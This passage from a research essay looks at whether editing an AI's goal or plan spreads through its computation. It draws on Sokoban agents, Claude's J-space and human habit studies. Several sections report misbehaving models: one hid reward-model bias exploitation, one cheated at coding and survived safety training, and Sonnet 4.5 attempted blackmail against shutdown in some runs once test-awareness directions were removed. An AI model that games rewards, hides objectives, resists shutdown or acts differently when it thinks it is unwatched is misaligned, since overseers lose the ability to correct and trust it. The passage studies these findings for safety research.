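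But the researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step, and the levels were designed so that an agent kept off the short route had one obvious alternative. The results therefore don't show that the new plan would have lasted after a single edit. When the researchers left the short route alone and only suggested the start of the long one, they had less success, especially with the agent's own path. They suspected the agent plans its walking mainly by avoiding certain squares. The unchanged search may also have kept finding the short route again.

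Another experiment gives stronger evidence that changing one part of the plan can change another. It used 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. If the agent pushes the box onto that target straight away, it can't reach the other box, at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels without time to think, but most of them with it. The researchers then edited only the agent's planned path, by adding a vector that represented the agent stepping into the corridor. With this edit, the agent could push the first box out of the way and solve levels it normally failed, even though the edit included nothing about that box.

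The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's path did no better than a random vector. Editing the box's path was much more effective in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between the two paths in layer 2 or just after it, so a later edit misses the check. An engineer could therefore make a correct edit too late in the computation for other parts of the network to adjust to it.

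The researchers also tested how the network responds when the board changes and its activations are left alone. In five examples, a wall appeared across a planned route, and the network found another way each time. In five others, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, but the network switched to it in only three. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. If so, a retargeted agent could keep parts of an old plan because they still work, and it would then use an inferior route until something blocked it.

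### How the network extends and prunes a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. They could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent planned movements, most of them for one direction each. High activation in a "box right" channel at a square means the agent plans to push a box right from there.

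To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the planning channels.

The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Small patterns of weights extend each route by copying its activation from one square to the next. They copy more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative activation, which the same weights spread back along the route. This weakens the failed route and lets another grow from an earlier junction. When two routes for a box compete, their directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

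Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning by making the negative values positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for near-term moves. They point out that negative values in the near-term channels also have other uses, which may explain the lower figure.

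The researchers also edited plans to make the agent take a different next action, and measured the results over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for box movement succeeded 86% of the time, and editing those for agent movement succeeded 53% of the time. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. Editing the channels that hold just the next action succeeded almost every time. But those channels sit right before the output, so this success is weak evidence of whether a change would spread through the rest of the plan.

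The connection between the box channels and the agent channels is more directly relevant to nested search. The agent channels copy the planned pushes, shifted one square to where the agent has to stand, then use their own weights to extend paths from the agent to the box. This is one of the closest things in a trained game-playing network to Wentworth's inner call, since one search sets the destination and another finds a way there. If the box plan changes, the agent's search gets a new destination without anyone editing that search. The likeness is partial because the two searches run side by side on separate weights, while Wentworth expected a single procedure to call itself.

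The same design could also preserve parts of an old plan. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, the network stores the later move in a long-term channel. Once the first box has passed, that move transfers to a short-term channel and takes effect. If an engineer edited only the short-term channel, the old move might return a few steps later. This would result from the network's normal way of storing upcoming moves, not from any part of it resisting the edit.

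### Changing how plans compete

Bush and colleagues changed which route the agent took, but the network still compared routes as before. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to editing the comparison itself. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. This disabled part of the rule for choosing between plans but did not replace it.

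Replacing the rule for choosing between routes would be difficult, because the network doesn't seem to store it as a score. Training penalised the agent 0.1 points per step, which favours short solutions, and the agent usually takes the shorter route. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of length in the planning channels. Routes grow by about a square at a time, so shorter ones usually connect first and then suppress the longer ones.

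They demonstrated this with routes of 13 and 7 squares to the same target. They wrote most of both routes into the network's memory, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both but chose the longer one, whose activation arrived more strongly. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, it chose the short one. This edit to the plan reveals something about the scoring rule, although they reported it for only one level.

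So an engineer who wanted to give the network a goal other than speed would find no length penalty to overwrite. Changing the weights that extend routes might change its preferences, but those weights also determine which routes it can find. Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they strengthened the weights that maintain the plan. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. With larger increases, its plans could get stuck in a loop. This supports Shah's worry that a goal may not be separable from the heuristics that serve it, at least in a network trained for only one goal.

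An agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) has something more like an explicit score. It learns a representation of each state, and the similarity between a state's representation and the goal's acts as an internal reward. In a maze of four rooms, the experimenters fixed the representations of one patch of floor. The agent often detoured through that patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. Here the edit did change how strongly a place attracted the agent, while the original goal continued to influence its behavior.

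Retargeting for alignment would probably need edits to the model's goals, but the most successful edits in these experiments changed plans.

### A nested optimizer after retargeting

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows conclusively that mesa-optimizers that act in the world exist. They point to its internal planning and to its learned values, which leave out the penalty for each step. If they are right, the network as a whole is a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs slightly from its training reward. That doesn't imply that it contains a second optimizer with its own objective.

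No known study has retargeted a network's main search and then measured the effect on a distinct optimizer nested inside it. The Sokoban work comes closest, because changing the box plan redirects the search for the agent's path. But the overall goal stayed the same, and nobody has shown that the path search has its own objective that could conflict with a new overall goal.

Recent experiments still focus on how the whole system behaves after an edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether a language model moving around a grid predicts a different action when its activations are replaced with those from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. *ManipScope* (2026) describes a similar swap in robot-control policies, using internal representations from a run with a different instruction. The robot's actions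 changed, but the experimenters could not establish that the swap had usefully transferred the other instruction's goal. They recommend checking the direction of an edit's effect, because an edit could change behaviour simply by disrupting the policy.

To run the missing experiment, researchers would have to show that the main search now pursued the new target, then apply the propagation test to the nested optimizer. A Sokoban network trained on only one objective is a poor candidate because its training did not reward it for keeping that objective separate from the rest of its planning. A network trained on several objectives, with the current one given as an input, would be a better starting point.

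## Whether a change inside a language model reaches the rest of its computation

In the Sokoban networks, a new plan for a box changed the destination in the search for the player's path, because one set of channels copied from the other. That connection joins two parts of a small network. A large language model does far more kinds of work, and a new top-level target would reach all the relevant parts only if they read the target or something that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a possible route for such a target in Anthropic's Claude models, but also found a great deal of computation that doesn't use it.

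### A workspace that many processes can read

Their search began from global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's 1988 account of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors for jobs such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds very little at once, so information competes to enter. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that entry is sudden. A faint stimulus either sets off activity across much of the brain or dies away in the circuits that first detected it.

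Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. The part of the theory that is useful for retargeting is the idea of a place where one change reaches many processes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. The researchers measured how a tiny change to the list at one layer affects the list at the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix for each layer,

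*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*],

where *h* is the list at that layer and *h*_final is the list at the last one. The model converts *h*_final directly into a score for each token it might produce next. The matrix therefore gives, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the middle of the network that makes the model more likely to produce that token sooner or later. On a single prompt, a direction might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging picks out directions that make the model ready to say the word in general.

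In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. In the first third of the layers it contains almost nothing readable, and in the last few it mostly contains the word the model is about to produce.

### Replacing a concept halfway through a thought

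One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. In the middle layers the direction for "spider" is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(*c*_swapped − *c*),

where the columns of *V* are the two directions and *c* holds the amount of each. If *c* were (5, 1), the swapped amounts would be (1, 5), so the edit would subtract 4 of "spider" and add 4 of "ant". It leaves everything else in the list alone. After the swap, the model answered 6.

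Across 50 prompts with a hidden middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the direction for "spider" had simply contained some "8", so that the swap changed the answer without any reasoning in between, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

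The researchers also built a representation of each hidden concept without using the J-space, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside the J-space made up only 10–15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space components at their original values. So most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

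Another experiment comes closer to testing propagation. The researchers made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that ask for a country's capital, language or continent. If each process reads the country from a common place, all the answers should change together. In 192 trials, covering 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common where the original concept had been only weakly active in the J-space, which suggests that the model was using another representation that the edit missed.

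### How far a changed fact resembles a changed goal

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights face a similar problem, which they call ripple effects. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model's answers about which country the tower is in and which airport is nearest should change too. The country swap is easier because it changes which country the model represents but leaves the stored facts about both countries alone, so the model can already answer questions about China.

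The same would be true of a new target that the model had often pursued before. If engineers changed the delivery van's target to something the network had never planned for, the network might have no stored consequences to retrieve. The swap is also temporary. The researchers applied it at every token, across a band of layers, while the model was answering, but a retargeted model would have to keep its new goal for weeks without further intervention.

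A more basic problem with the analogy is that the tower's location determines its country in any circumstances, but what a goal requires depends on the circumstances, so the model has to plan. A model can also answer questions about a goal correctly without acting on it. The van's network might output that saving fuel means avoiding fast roads and still insert its old list of junctions round Birmingham.

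### Computation that bypasses the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested directly for processes that ignore a change in the J-space. They gave the model short passages without naming the language, asked it to perform a task on each, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

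| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Detects a French sentence | Detects a French sentence |

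The pattern was much the same for all eight passages. "Spanish" was active in the J-space during every task, including those where changing it had no effect, so the continuation must have relied on some other record of the language.

In a second experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same width. To break the lines in the right places, it had to track how many characters each one contained, but no such number appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

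Heuristics and stored routines seem likely to work like the line breaks. Training repeats them often enough for the model to run them without the workspace, so a new target placed there might never reach them. The old routine would then distort the result even though the correct target was active in the same layers. The line-length experiment offers some hope, because the model brought the number into the J-space once a question required it. A model with reason to examine one of its routines might bring the routine's output into the J-space in the same way, though nobody has tested this with a goal.

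Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's ten most active directions at each token and tested the model on fourteen kinds of task to see how much depends on the J-space as a whole. The model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. It fell below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, writing sonnets, and answering questions with an unstated middle step. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working. The researchers think the written working held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have carried.

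It is less clear whether concepts can influence behaviour from outside the J-space for long. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, Viswanath split concepts such as "secrecy" into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and injected each separately. The model reported the first part and denied the second. A tool that describes activations in words still detected the second part, which Viswanath says was steering the model's behaviour. If this result is correct, an edit confined to the J-space could leave much of an old goal still influencing behaviour from outside it. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found in their own tests that the part outside the J-space had little effect unless it re-entered the J-space. Their tests covered verbal reports and short factual questions, so both findings could be correct.

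### How widely the model broadcasts its workspace

The network's weights also favour the J-space. The component of each layer that processes every token separately amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, was especially good at copying the J-space. When the researchers implanted concepts and asked the model what it had detected, it named the right concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% with these heads switched off. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the special heads changed the model's most likely next token at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

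In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, argue that this isn't yet strong evidence for a single workspace. The method finds directions by their effect on later output, so it was always likely to find ones that influence a lot of the network, and each could do so by a separate mechanism. They also point out that the workspace in the original theory sends information to every processor. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate processors in a language model. Without them, it is hard to say what "every" would mean, and many circuits might receive no information at all.

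This objection matters more for retargeting than the dispute about consciousness does. Engineers need a new goal to reach particular parts of the model, and they can't tell from an average over the whole network which parts the goal doesn't reach.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability work at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He and two collaborators reproduced the central findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The results for hidden middle steps were weaker: swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the concept before it. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus "capital city", the model can get from "France" to "Paris" without a real second step. They could not replicate the arithmetic and poetry experiments at all, and he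 thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model may be the reason.

### Replacing the planned end of a line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, and that replacing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote one word at a time without much forethought. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". That line had to make sense as well as rhyme, so its ending restricted the words before it.

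Gurnee and colleagues obtained the same effect in the J-space. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". They hadn't edited "coming", but it changed to "morning" because the process that fills in the line used the new ending. An inner call that receives a different destination behaves in much the same way.

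It is uncertain how many models plan in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of open models at more than ten sizes. A simple classifier could extract information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, more easily in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them to write the next line. An engineer who used a classifier to find a model's goal might likewise edit activations that have no influence on what the model does.

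Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report more positive results. In many models, they could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by adding a vector to the activations. The difference may arise because a strong enough vector can push a model towards a word whether or not the model would normally have used a plan at that point. If so, successfully adding a goal would not prove that the model had been storing its goal there.

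Gurnee and colleagues also changed a decision. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or change its choice. Before it answered, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" or "switch". When they swapped these words between the happy and sad versions, the model's choice reversed in both. Like the rhyme swap, this edit changed the model's plan but not its goal.

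### Objectives that stay in the model

If a model has an overall objective, that objective may be active even when it is irrelevant to the task. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that the programs that score answers during training have certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases without revealing this.

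Gurnee and colleagues later looked for this objective in the model's J-space at the start of its answers. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the 25 strongest words on all three kinds of prompt they tried, including a plain multiplication. The words appeared most often on prompts related to the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the special training.

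This suggests that engineers might be able to find such an objective, because it leaves a trace they can read. The experiment does not show what would happen if they replaced it. After so much training, adding chocolate to recipes could have become a routine that no longer depends on the objective, like the line breaks. Nanda warns that such narrow training tends to make a model represent the trained subject all the time, so an objective that formed during ordinary training might be much harder to detect.

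In another model, a correction changed some behaviour but not the rest. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then rewarded it for success at coding. It learned to cheat on many tasks and began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. After further safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved on longer coding tasks, where it acted more independently.

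Gurnee and colleagues counted words related to deception in the J-space of four versions of this model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. A version without the documents or the coding rewards had almost none. The words were common after the documents alone and more common after the coding rewards. Safety training made them less common but did not remove them. They didn't appear in any version on prompts unrelated to coding.

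This has at least two possible explanations. The model might have a single bad objective that safety training stopped it from acting on in chats. Or it might have several tendencies that different situations activate, as shard theory would predict, and safety training might have changed only some of them. The second explanation doesn't require any part of the model to resist the correction, because a tendency can persist if it is inactive during the training that would have weakened it. In either case, testing the corrected model only in chats would have been misleading.

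A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. In one fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company planned to shut it down, and it had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the J-space directions that marked the situation as artificial. In most runs the edited model still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda thinks this result is less reliable than the others, because the edit also stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The result is still a reason to test for propagation in situations that the model treats as real.

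A trace of an old preference sometimes has no visible effect. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options with no agreed answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer, selecting its less preferred option. "BUT" became strongly active in the J-space, yet the model argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%. An engineer who found a similar signal after retargeting would need to check whether it changed the model's behaviour before counting it as opposition.

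### Training new considerations into the workspace

In their last experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space through training rather than direct edits. They took 10,000 partly finished tasks, interrupted each with a question, such as what principles the model should be considering, and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a thoughtful reflection. They trained it only on the reflections, not on carrying out the tasks, and then tested it without interruptions.

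In one test, the model had to write a progress report as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Graders scored the reports for dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" also became more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the model from before this training made no difference. So the change in how the model would reflect had affected its reports, almost entirely through the workspace.

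In the second test, the researchers gave the model professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after training, and rose to 0.23 when they removed 63 related directions. The same removal raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that rise was unrelated to the training. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the rest of the improvement depended on other contents of the workspace, or on changes that their method couldn't detect.

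These are the clearest results so far in which something like a value, rather than a fact or a rhyme, spread to behaviour that nobody had trained directly. But the training made the model consider honesty during its tasks without replacing the goal of those tasks.

### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

If one model contained several agents, they could all receive a new goal through a shared workspace without any of them adopting it. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models that reason in text, such as DeepSeek-R1, learn to imitate a conversation between different perspectives. When the experimenters rewarded models only for correct answers, conversational behaviour increased. Models also improved faster if they had first learned from examples written as conversations rather than monologues.

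This is evidence that conversation is a useful form for reasoning, but a voice can be useful without having a goal. An objection in the middle of a proof may work like a check that the model has learned to run at that point. The reward in these experiments also depended on the final answer, so no voice received more reward for winning the argument. If the voices had their own aims, training would have favoured the ones whose aims led to correct answers, as it favours any other part that helps.

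Changing the model's target would help to distinguish a critic from a stored habit or a subagent. Suppose that one part of the delivery van's planning keeps producing arguments against toll roads. If it starts producing arguments against steep hills once the target is saving fuel, it is a critic that serves whatever goal the model has. If it still produces arguments against tolls, it may be a stored habit or a subagent, and only a subagent would search for new arguments after the other parts had rebutted the old ones.

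Unlike the members of a logarithmic pool, which each have their own fixed preferences, the voices in a model's reasoning all come from the same weights, and each can read everything the others have written. A critic that appears in one piece of reasoning also stops existing when the text ends. Any goal it has must come from the prompt, the earlier text, or something in the weights that repeatedly produces the same critic. Engineers could remove the first two sources by starting the retargeted model with an empty context, but the third would remain.

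## Whether a changed goal reaches habits in animals and people

Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether engineers could easily change the goal of an adult's planning by editing their brain, which nobody has done. Shah doubted it because he thought that people, like other capable systems, are mostly tuned to the situations they learned in. Wentworth expected it to work because people redirect their planning whenever they take on an unfamiliar job, as his acquaintance Benito often did. He predicted that someone whose planning had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly.

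Benito's jobs are good evidence that people can plan toward new goals. They are weaker evidence about the effects of editing a person's goal, because he presumably took each job to get something else he wanted, and he could have refused. Wentworth's prediction of single-mindedness also requires the search to replace the stored answers that he says people mostly act on. If the edited person used the search as rarely as before, most of their day might not change. Psychologists have tested a small version of this problem for more than forty years by changing a reward's value and checking whether a practised action changes too.

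### Making a reward worthless

The standard method is outcome devaluation. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they make the pellets worthless to the rat, either by feeding it until it is full or by making it sick after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering pellets, because tasting them could teach the rat that pressing now leads to something bad. In this test, the rat has reason to press less only if it knows that pressing brings pellets and takes account of their new value.

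Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the other food, so a general loss of appetite couldn't explain the result.

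In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

### Attempts to train habits in people

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found the same effect of training in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. When tested afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. Activity in the posterior putamen, a deep brain region that other studies link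 to habits, increased with practice.

When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the field nine years later, this was still the only experiment to show that extra training makes people's actions less sensitive to their outcomes. All five of their own attempts to produce the effect had failed, including two that repeated the snack experiment.

| Task | How the outcome lost its value | Shorter training | Longer training |
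|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | Researchers disconnected the shock to one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Researchers removed one earpiece | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn coins | Some coins now cost points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn snacks (New York) | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
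| Press a key to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In all five experiments, participants responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training didn't reliably weaken this effect. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other wrist. In New York, the one-day group made 0.24 fewer presses per second for the devalued snack and 0.42 more for the other, a gap of 0.66. The gap was 0.84 in the three-day group, where a habit should have made it smaller.

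The original result may have depended on when participants heard one instruction. Tricomi's participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, so the one-day group took the test the same day and the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect that this difference is minor. They also suggest that the stress of lying in a brain scanner might have encouraged habits in the original study.

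These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment still made some responses for the devalued outcome, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room.

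### A habit or an unchanged goal

Two later studies, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues in a scanner, also found no effect of longer training. Both teams then sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed. Most had barely adjusted, even after a single day of training, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

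Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. Nobody made them eat what they earned during the test, so they might have been saving it for later or pressing because they were bored. In the researchers' version, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment, and then learned that one of the two would now reduce the payment.

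Longer training again made no significant difference to how much people adjusted. The researchers classed 71 students as adjusting strongly and 36 as adjusting less, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. Strong adjusters made up 31 of the 55 students trained for one day and 40 of the 52 trained for three days, the opposite of what would be expected if longer training built habits. Students who rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant tended to change their pressing less.

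That correlation was only 0.32, and it was 0.20 and 0.28 in the two earlier datasets, so most of the variation has some other source. People also have a stronger reason to override a habit when the reward costs them money than when it is a snack they are tired of. The study is therefore better evidence against habits forming in a day than against habits in general. It also illustrates how engineers could misjudge a retargeted model, by blaming a stored routine for an old behaviour that continues because the edit failed to change the main goal.

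### Less than half a second to choose

People may form habits in these experiments but suppress them when they have time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested this after training participants for 1,440 trials over six days. Participants learned whether to phone or cycle to each of four organisations, identified by the colour of its building. The correct choice earned points and a picture of either people or a landscape. In the test, a building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before a tone, and participants had to respond in time with the tone.

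For one group of 28 participants, two of the organisations now required the other response. With less than half a second to prepare, they chose correctly on 89% of trials with unchanged organisations but on 64% with changed ones. Their use of the old response fell by 19 percentage points when they had 0.3 seconds more to prepare, and by 28 points with the longest preparation times.

The other group, of 29, learned that their character was bored with either people or landscapes, and that they should ignore the organisations linked to that outcome. Even with less than half a second, they held back on about 83% of those trials. Their errors didn't fall with more time. But people under time pressure also failed to respond to organisations that were still worth contacting, so the researchers calculated

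habit index = 1 − (*P*(press | valued) − *P*(press | devalued)).

Someone who pressed on 80% of valued trials and 15% of devalued ones would score 0.35 on the index. The group's index fell only slightly with time, from 0.38 to 0.32, while the group with changed responses fell from 0.50 to 0.10 on a similar index.

The larger effect appeared when the participants' goal stayed the same and only the way to achieve it changed, which is closer to a change of plan than a change of goal. Time pressure mattered much less when an outcome lost its value. Memory seems to have contributed to the errors, since participants' knowledge of which organisation led to which picture fell from 93% to 79% over the week. Those who remembered less also tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to can't adjust it to a new goal, even if they have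 fully adopted that goal.

### Two controllers in competition

A common explanation for these results is that the brain has two controllers. The goal-directed controller predicts what each action will lead to and evaluates the result. The habitual controller stores a value for each action and repeats whatever has worked. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes a version in which the less uncertain controller determines behavior. The goal-directed controller is usually less uncertain early in training, and the habitual one later.

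The difference between them is easy to calculate. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a rat that earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, until poison changes the food's value to −1. The goal-directed controller can work out straight away that pressing now leads to −1. A habitual controller typically learns by a rule such as

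*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *Q* is the stored value of pressing, *r* is the reward that follows and *α* is the learning rate. If *Q* is 1 and *α* is 0.1, it stays at 1 after the poisoning, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. If pressing then brought poisoned food, *Q* would drop to 0.8, then 0.62, and would be negative after seven presses. In the test, no food arrives, so *r* is 0 and *Q* is still about 0.35 after ten presses. It would fall by the same amount if the food were as good as ever.

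Under this account, a new goal immediately changes the output of the goal-directed controller but not the stored values. The new goal could still change the animal's behavior if the goal-directed controller overrides the habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a framework in which this happens when the habitual response becomes inappropriate. The habit would remain stored, and might return whenever the goal-directed controller was occupied with another task or had too little time.

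Evidence from brain damage supports the division between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* reports that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which roughly corresponds to the putamen in people, stay goal-directed even after extended training. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes habits appear early.

We therefore can't tell from a persistent action alone which controller is responsible. In earlier studies, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for devalued outcomes more than other people did. This could reflect strong habits, but de Wit and colleagues favour weak goal-directed control, partly because brain scans showed differences in a region linked to planning and not in the putamen. An old routine might also persist in a retargeted model because the main search has too little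 influence to override it. Removing that routine wouldn't strengthen the search, so other old routines could still persist.

### A planner that chooses whole habits

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that the two processes form a hierarchy. Practice joins separate actions into a sequence, and a goal-directed planner chooses between single actions and whole sequences. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, gives the example of someone who makes tea so often that putting the teabag in the pot, adding water and pouring have become a single action. Once the person decides to make tea, the steps follow automatically.

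The two accounts make different predictions for tasks with two choices in a row. If a habitual first choice begins a stored sequence, the second choice should be habitual too. If separate controllers compete at each step, the second choice needn't be habitual even when the first is. Dezfouli and Balleine tested people on such a task and found that hierarchical models fitted their choices better.

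Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe rats that learned two action sequences, each for a different food. When one food lost its value, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often, but their individual responses didn't adjust. If the experimenters had measured only single responses, they would have concluded that the new value had no effect.

On this account, a changed goal affects which sequence is chosen but not the steps inside it. A tea drinker who switches to coffee no longer starts the tea-making sequence. One who only wants to give up sugar may still add it if that is a step in the sequence. The hierarchical agents that learn by reward have the same limitation when their top level can choose a stored policy but can't alter it.

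Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) found that people sometimes choose the goal itself by habit and then plan how to reach it. Replacing the planner's current goal then has only a brief effect, as it does with a planner that different shards call, because the habit will supply the old goal the next time its cue appears.

### A habit that looks like a subagent

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for poisoned pellets may be responding to the lever without any goal, or it may contain a subagent that still seeks the pellets. One way to check would be to remove the lever and offer another route to them. If the rat then looked for another way to get the pellets, that would suggest a subagent, because a stored response would have nothing to trigger it. The popcorn experiment points towards a stored response, because people's habit stopped predicting how much they ate when they sat in a different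 room.

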